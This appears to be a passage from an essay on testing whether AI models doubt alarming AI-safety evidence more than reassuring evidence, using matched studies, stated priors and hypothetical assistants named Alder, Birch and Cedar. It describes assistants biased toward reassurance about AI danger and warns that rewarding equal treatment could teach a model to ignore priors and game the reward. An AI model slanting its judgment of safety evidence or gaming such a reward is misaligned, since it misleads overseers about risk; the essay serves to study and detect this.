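A tester could describe a language model to an assistant and ask in how many of 10,000 conversations the model deceived its users. Suppose the assistant's median estimate is 820. In a new conversation, the tester gives the assistant the same description and estimate, along with a message that says either "the true count is above 820" or "the true count is below 820". The message comes from one of two scripts, one that works and one with a misplaced minus sign that always reverses its answer. The tester tells the assistant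 that a coin flip decided which script to run, and asks how likely it is that the working script produced the message.

The trust gap is the assistant's answer after "below" minus its answer after "above". Like the scrutiny gap, it is positive when the assistant doubts alarming evidence more than reassuring evidence. An assistant that answers 56% after "below" and 44% after "above" has a trust gap of +12 percentage points.

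The tester should check the median by asking the assistant, in separate conversations, how likely the count is to be above 820 and how likely it is to be below. If the assistant answers 45% and 55%, an unbiased reader with the same belief would have a trust gap of +10, so only 2 of the 12 points suggest bias. As with matched pairs, half the items should ask about honest conversations instead.

This test works on real subjects because the tester doesn't have to supply a prior or know the right one. Its main weakness is that a capable assistant may recognise the puzzle and answer 50% every time. The assistant's trust gap would then be zero even if it would have criticised an alarming study more harshly in ordinary work. The median test also measures how much the assistant trusts a source, not how it assesses a study's methods, so the tester still needs matched pairs.

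### Three assistants with the same gap

Suppose a tester gives matched pairs of studies to three assistants, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Each study, like the earlier one, is equally likely to be reliable or worthless, and each assistant rates the probability that it is reliable. The tester sets the prior by stating that 20, 100 or 180 of 200 comparable models had the dangerous ability.

| Prior probability of danger | Unbiased reader | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
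|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +36 | +36 | +36 | +36 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | +36 | +18 |
| 90% | −36 | −36 | +36 | 0 |

A tester who used only the 10% prior would find nothing wrong with Alder, Birch or Cedar, because that prior justifies their gap of +36. Testing at the other two priors shows how they differ. Alder's gap changes exactly as it should with the prior, so the prior explains all of it. Birch doubts alarming studies by the same amount however common the danger is, so its gap is correct at 10% only by coincidence. Cedar's gap changes only half as much as it should, which leaves it 18 points too skeptical of alarming studies at a prior of 50%.

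A bias toward alarming evidence can look like fairness when danger is unlikely. An assistant with gaps of 0, −18 and −36 at the three priors treats both studies alike at the lowest prior, although the alarming one warrants more doubt there. The bias becomes visible at the 50% prior.

### Estimating the bias

Since an unbiased reader has no gap at a prior of 50% when errors are equally likely in both directions, the average gap that an assistant shows there is an estimate of its bias. The 95% confidence interval is

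average gap ± 1.96 × standard deviation / √(number of pairs)

With 100 pairs and the standard deviation of 20 points assumed earlier, the interval extends 3.9 points each way. This puts the bias between about −4 and +4 for Alder, +14 and +22 for Cedar, and +32 and +40 for Birch. Alder could still have a small bias in either direction.

The results at 10% and 90% provide a second estimate. The gaps that these priors justify are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the average:

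bias = (gap at 10% + gap at 90%) / 2

For Cedar this gives (36 + 0) / 2 = 18, the same as at 50%. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, either the bias changes with the prior or the assistant did not use the tester's stated priors.

### Whether the prior was justified

Alder passes the test at 50%, but its own priors may still be wrong. To check them, the tester needs to backtest Alder on real claims without stating a base rate. Suppose Alder gives a probability of about 10% to each of 100 claims of danger that researchers have since settled. If about 10 proved true, Alder's low prior was justified, and so was the extra doubt about alarming studies that came with it. If 30 proved true, the prior should have been nearer 30%, which justifies a gap of only +16. The other 20 points of Alder's +36 gap come from underestimating the danger.

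The tester should also check the claims that Alder considered 90% likely. If only 70% of them proved true, Alder is overconfident in both directions but not tilted toward reassurance. If 97% proved true, Alder underestimates danger at both ends of the scale, which is a tilt toward reassurance. The matched pairs did not reveal this tilt because the tester had supplied the priors.

A backtest might also show that part of Cedar's gap is justified. If flawed studies in some field come out alarming 70% of the time, an unbiased reader has a gap of +21 even at a prior of 50%. Cedar's +18 would be about right for studies from that field. The gap would still be a bias if the tester had told Cedar that errors were equally likely in both directions.

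### Priors that the assistant ignores or misreports

The three-assistant test assumes that an assistant adopts the prior it receives, but it may not. Suppose an unbiased assistant ignores the stated base rates and uses its own 10% estimate of the probability of danger. Its gap will be +36 at all three stated priors, the same as Birch's. If it instead averages its own 10% with the stated figure on the log-odds scale, its gaps will be +36, +21 and 0, almost the same as Cedar's.

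This worry is realistic, because a small model only partly followed the supplied estimates in the clinical tests. The tester can check by asking the assistant how likely the danger is before showing it the study. Models often just repeat a stated figure, so it also helps to ask how likely the study is to come out alarming. An assistant with a prior of 50% should answer 50% to this second question. The assistant that settles halfway when given a prior of 50% should answer 40%, because its actual prior is 25%. An unbiased reader with that prior has a gap of +21, so the apparent bias disappears.

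If the tester uses the assistant's own priors instead, random errors in them can make an unbiased assistant look biased. Suppose the tester plots the gap against the elicited prior for many claims, fits a straight line and reads off the gap at 50%. If half the variation in the elicited priors is noise, the line will be only half as steep as it should be. For an unbiased assistant whose priors average 30%, the average gap is about +16. The line should fall to zero at 50% but will fall only to about +8, which looks like a bias against alarms. Asking for each prior many times reduces this error. Choosing claims whose priors average 50% removes most of it, because the line is accurate near the average prior even if it is too flat.

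The prior can also change while the assistant thinks. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested six models' reasoning about forecasting questions, debatable opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model judged how strongly each step of the reasoning supported a conclusion. When the models reasoned alone, high estimates tended to rise and low ones to fall in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject.

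For the decisions about papers, the average score was 0.086 per step of reasoning. At that rate, a claim that starts 20 points below another is about 30 points below it after five steps. A tester who asks for a quick prior but lets the assistant reason at length about the study may therefore subtract the wrong amount for the gap that the priors justify. Both requests should allow the same amount of reasoning. Telling the models to think critically is unlikely to solve the problem, since the average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction.

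### Invented topics and real ones

An assistant might judge evidence about an invented model fairly but still be biased about AI risk in general, or about its own developer. Thaler's results give a reason to expect this. People were biased about their own performance, and testing their trust in good news about infant mortality would not have revealed that bias.

The tester can check whether invented topics understate the bias by moving in stages from harmless topics to sensitive ones. The first pairs might concern semicolons in a model's answers, the next deception by an unnamed model, and the last deception by a model from the assistant's own developer. If the gap at a 50% prior grows from one stage to the next, the invented topics did understate the bias. The assistant is less likely to accept a stated prior of 50% when the topic is more real, so the median test is more useful in the later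 stages. If the trust gap is also larger for the developer's model, a prior about that model doesn't explain the increase.

### When the bias is in the prior

The hardest objection is that the prior may itself be the bias, as with the assistant that always divides the odds of danger by nine. On real claims, nobody can tell its answers from those of an unbiased assistant with a lower prior, because of the equivalence Little proved. Supplying the prior helps because the tester then knows where the assistant should start. If this assistant divides the odds after reading the base rate, its gaps at stated priors of 10%, 50% and 90% will be +46, +36 and 0, instead of the +36, 0 and −36 expected from an unbiased assistant.

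An assistant that distrusts all base rates it is given could produce similar gaps. To check for this, the tester can state the same 50% base rate for a harmless claim, such as that a certain kind of training adds semicolons to answers. If the assistant accepts 50% for semicolons but lowers it to 10% for deception, general distrust doesn't explain the difference.

The tester can also watch a prior form. The assistant starts at 50% on an invented claim and reads two alarming and two reassuring studies of equal strength, as did the reader who dismissed both alarming studies and ended at 6%. The tester asks for its estimate after each study. If the estimate ends well below 50%, the biased reading took place during the test, and the tester can see which study the assistant dismissed. The tester should vary the order of the studies here too.

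Neither method shows how the assistant acquired its views on real safety questions during training. For those questions, the tester has to rely on settled claims or on the record of comparable models. Where neither exists, the tester can report the assistant's prior and its response to evidence, but can't establish whether that prior is biased.

### Why one score is not enough

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's AI Safety Fellows programme, gives a reason not to combine the scrutiny gap, trust gap, asymmetry index and error gap into a single measure of fairness. It divides failures to seek the truth into seven kinds, including confirmation bias, repeating common wisdom, inconsistent beliefs and hidden sycophancy in a model's reasoning. The study found potentially useful measures for six of them, but its attempt to measure the seventh, making claims too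 vague to test, failed.

If the measures had captured one underlying ability, training a model on one of them should usually have improved its results on the others. But in the study, training was useless or harmful about half the time when models were tested on other measures or subjects. Few pairs of measures showed consistent improvement. In one that did, training for consistency on conceptual questions also made models better at clearing up confusion about them.

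The study also compared accuracy on two tasks, forecasting events and judging academic papers, under different system prompts. The correlation was zero, so prompts that helped with one task were no more likely to help with the other. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the prompts changed forecasting accuracy only slightly, with average Brier scores ranging from 0.215 to 0.235. With so little variation, a correlation would be hard to detect. The paper describes the study as "stage-setting", and none of its measures compares alarming findings with reassuring ones.

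An assistant with a small scrutiny gap may still update unevenly or have inaccurate priors. Alder has no bias at a prior of 50% but could have a large error gap in the backtest. Averaging the two measures would make Alder look slightly biased in everything, when its actual problem is that it underestimates danger before reading any study. Alder would need better information about how common the danger is, while Birch would need to change how it reads studies. Testers should therefore report each measure separately.

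### Training for equal treatment

A developer who finds a bias may try to remove it by rewarding the assistant for treating alarming and reassuring findings equally. This could teach the assistant false balance, which means presenting two conclusions as equally credible when the evidence favours one.

Suppose the reward depends on giving equal ratings to both versions of a matched pair. Equal ratings are right when the question is about the study's design, but when the question is whether the finding is correct, they are right only if the prior is 50%. An assistant could earn the reward by learning to ignore priors. In the earlier example with a 10% prior, an alarming study should raise the probability of danger to 21%, but an assistant that ignores the prior would answer 70%. With a 90% prior, a reassuring study should lower the probability to 79%, but the same assistant would answer 30%.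 It would overestimate unlikely dangers and underestimate likely ones.

Such an assistant would have a gap of zero at 10%, 50% and 90%. It would get a perfect score on both estimates of bias given earlier, because it favors neither conclusion. The fault would show in its individual gaps at 10% and 90%, which should be +36 and −36. A developer who trains for equal treatment should therefore keep testing at unequal priors and check that the gaps are close to those of an unbiased reader.

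No published experiment appears to have trained an assistant this way and then looked for false balance. The poor transfer in the truth-seeking study shows that training on one measure can harm another, but not that this training would cause false balance. The risk probably depends on what the developer rewards. Adding pairs in which one study really is worse would help, with the alarming study the worse one in half of them. The assistant would then lose reward for calling every pair equal or for always criticising the same side.

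Another option is to reward accuracy rather than equality. If a claim has a 10% chance of being true, answering 10% gives an expected Brier score of 0.09, while answering 50% gives 0.25 (lower is better), so an assistant gains nothing by pretending the matter is evenly balanced. In the truth-seeking study, training with the Brier score on forecasting questions improved calibration and the ability to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. But training on safety findings would require findings whose outcomes are known. If true alarms are confirmed sooner than false ones are refuted, the assistant would learn to believe alarms too readily.

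An assistant can also avoid false balance by reporting its prior and the strength of the evidence separately. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* points out that people often delegate an analysis to learn what a particular body of evidence shows. They may not expect the answer to depend on the agent's own beliefs, or may be wrong about what those beliefs are. In the 10% example, the assistant could report that the alarming study multiplies the odds of danger by about 2.3, raising its own estimate from 10% to 21%. A reader who would start from 30% can then work out that the study should raise their estimate to 50%.
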